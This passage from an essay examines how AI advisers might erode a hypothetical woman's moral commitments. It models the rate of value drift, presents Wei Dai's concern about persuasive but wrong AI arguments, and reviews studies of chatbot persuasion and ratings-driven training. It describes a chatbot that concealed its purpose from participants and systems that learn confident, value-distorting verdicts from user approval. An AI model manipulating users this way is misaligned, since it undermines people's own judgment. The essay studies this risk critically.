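If Marta meets ten such arguments a year, in books and in conversations with her colleague, she will need 52 years to meet 520. An AI system that gives her ten a week will get her to the same number in one year. Although the arguments are no better, her values will change as much in that year as they otherwise would in 52.

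The calculation assumes that Marta never recovers a commitment, becomes more resistant or forms a new one, and that every argument counts against her commitments. The table relaxes two of these assumptions, one at a time, and shows the share of her original commitments that remains after a year.

| Assumption | Ten arguments a year | Ten arguments a week |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery or resistance | 90% | 0.5% |
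| Each week she regains a tenth of everything she has lost | about 98% | about 54% |
| She grows warier, so the second argument has half the force of the first, the third a third, and so on | 97% | 93% |

If Marta cannot recover, the pace of arguments affects only how soon she loses her commitments. If she can, it also affects how many she keeps. At ten arguments a year, she would have time to recover between them and would keep about 98% of her original commitments for life. If she becomes warier, the pace hardly matters. All these figures count only her original commitments, so including new ones would not change them, but she might then have as many values as before.

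The figures also suggest that waiting before an irreversible choice can help if Marta's view recovers over time. If she has fallen to 54% and stops discussing the matter for four weeks, she will be back to about 70%. If she doesn't recover at all, waiting alone won't help. The shifts in the experiments lasted at least two weeks, so a short cooling-off period may do little unless she spends it hearing from people who disagree with the AI. Delay also does harm when the new view is right. For example, an eighteenth-century merchant who had just decided to sell his shares in slave ships would have stayed invested in the slave trade while he waited.

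### Persuasive arguments that nobody has time to check

Wei Dai, whose hypothesis about moral simplification came up earlier, worries that AI could corrupt human values even while trying to help. He compares people to image-recognition systems, which can do well on ordinary pictures but fail on ones altered to fool them. Human values may likewise give sensible results only in fairly familiar situations. An AI that searches for what people want, or for arguments they find convincing, may come across cases where their judgment fails. For example, if people ask it for moral arguments, it could produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

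Dai thinks defending people against manipulation is harder than manipulating them. Developers can train a system to persuade just by checking whether people changed their minds, but to train one to protect people, they need a way to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a reliable one. He also expects people with complex, uncertain values to be at a disadvantage against people with simple ones. Marta, for example, would find it harder than a strict utilitarian to say exactly what her AI should protect.

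One critic replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react intuitively, so they should notice when something is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, and he doubted that they would protect people against a much stronger persuader. Another critic asked how a person's values could be mistaken if they are the standard of what is good for that person. But identifying drift does not require an outside standard, since Marta's later values can be judged against the commitments she started with.

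It might help to have the AI argue the other side equally persuasively. Dai replied that friends might then stop sharing their arguments with you, for fear of what your AI would persuade you to believe instead.

Others doubt that moral argument has so much power, since most people ignore philosophy. Dai partly agrees. He believes careful philosophical reasoning is the best route to moral progress, but that most people don't care about it and competition for status drives most changes in moral views. In a debate with him, another writer added that intellectuals have often been the fiercest believers in ideologies, while ordinary people who nominally shared them took them less seriously. Schwitzgebel and Rust's finding that philosophers don't generally rate ethicists as better behaved also suggests that moral argument has limited power. So does the utilitarian chatbot, which changed people's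 answers to dilemmas but had no detectable knock-on effect on their politics.

This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will turn the public into utilitarians, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will influence people in small ways, because moral advice from an AI rarely looks like philosophy. Marta, for example, might ask a chatbot every month how to divide her money without ever reading a utilitarian philosopher.

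### Sound arguments and manipulation

The chatbot that concealed its purpose from participants is a clear case of manipulation. It fails the test of whether people would endorse the process in advance. An open argument is harder to object to. Suppose an AI gives Marta accurate figures about poverty, points out that she already accepts that everyone counts equally, and lets her think. If she then stops the lessons, she will say that she learned something. A critic must either find a fault in the argument or claim that she was better off not hearing it, which is a hard thing to tell an adult.

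A strong objection to open argument remains, however, because how convincing an argument is is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots with opposing principles, and each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. If there is a right answer where the principles conflict, at least one group must have moved away from it. Tamura and colleagues likewise changed the minds of about a third of participants by opposing whatever they had said first. Every argument an AI gives Marta could be honest and reasonable, but she could still end up with a distorted view if forty of them favoured impartiality and two favoured devotion.

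This also makes drift hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues searched the conversations they studied for signs that users had made value judgments at odds with their own values, such as later regret, and found no cases. They consider this a lower bound, because people may not return to the chat to express regret. A search for regret would also miss anyone who came to approve of the change.

### Could an AI adviser protect people's commitments?

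In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed that AI act as a Socratic assistant, which would question people's reasoning and supply facts but leave the conclusion to them. Some people already use chatbots in roughly this way. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions in which several users valued AI for helping them step back from their immediate emotions and think more carefully about ethical questions. Others doubted that AI should have any role in forming moral beliefs.

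Stepping back from emotion is useful to someone who is about to send an angry message. But it may also change commitments that rest on emotion, since the philosophy students who came to rely less on intuition also changed their views more. Socratic questions also put pressure on people. Marta's colleague unsettled her just by asking for a principle. A more careful assistant would also ask whether she needs a single principle and what she would lose by adopting one.

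An AI could go further and defend commitments that people struggle to put into words. Marta cannot easily explain what she owes a dead friend, whereas utilitarians have had two centuries to refine their arguments. A model could draw on novels, religious traditions and philosophers who write about love to make the best case for her side. The rule-based chatbot shows that AI can also argue people away from utilitarianism, but it defended rules, and none of these experiments tested a chatbot designed to defend loyalty to a particular person.

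Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which AI advisers people would choose. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended what the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. The second gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what they favoured. The third matched the participant's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. Participants most often wanted to ask the second adviser, which they picked 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the third.

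This suggests that people want more than agreement, which is encouraging. But it may also show how people's values could drift while they feel understood. Such an adviser might use Marta's love for her daughter as a reason to stop acting on that love, by telling her that a loving mother should show her daughter what fairness looks like and give the lesson money away. The experiment does not show that this would work, because Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not whether it changed their minds. They also inferred each person's favoured decision from a questionnaire, so the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have been what the participant wanted to do. People were warier of giving AI control. When they considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisers 38% of the time if the AI would act for them, compared with 12% if it would only give advice.

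Marta could protect herself by writing down her commitments before she starts, along with how strongly she holds each one and why. The record would let her notice a coherence shift she would otherwise miss. She should treat it as evidence, not as a veto on changing her mind, because a veto would also preserve her prejudices. The record would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the people it was trying to convince.

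AI companies may have little commercial reason to build advisers like this. By Sharma and colleagues' standard, a good adviser helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. But among the conversations they chose to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the AI risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A system trained on such ratings could learn to give Marta a confident verdict on the violin lessons, and she might thank it for that.
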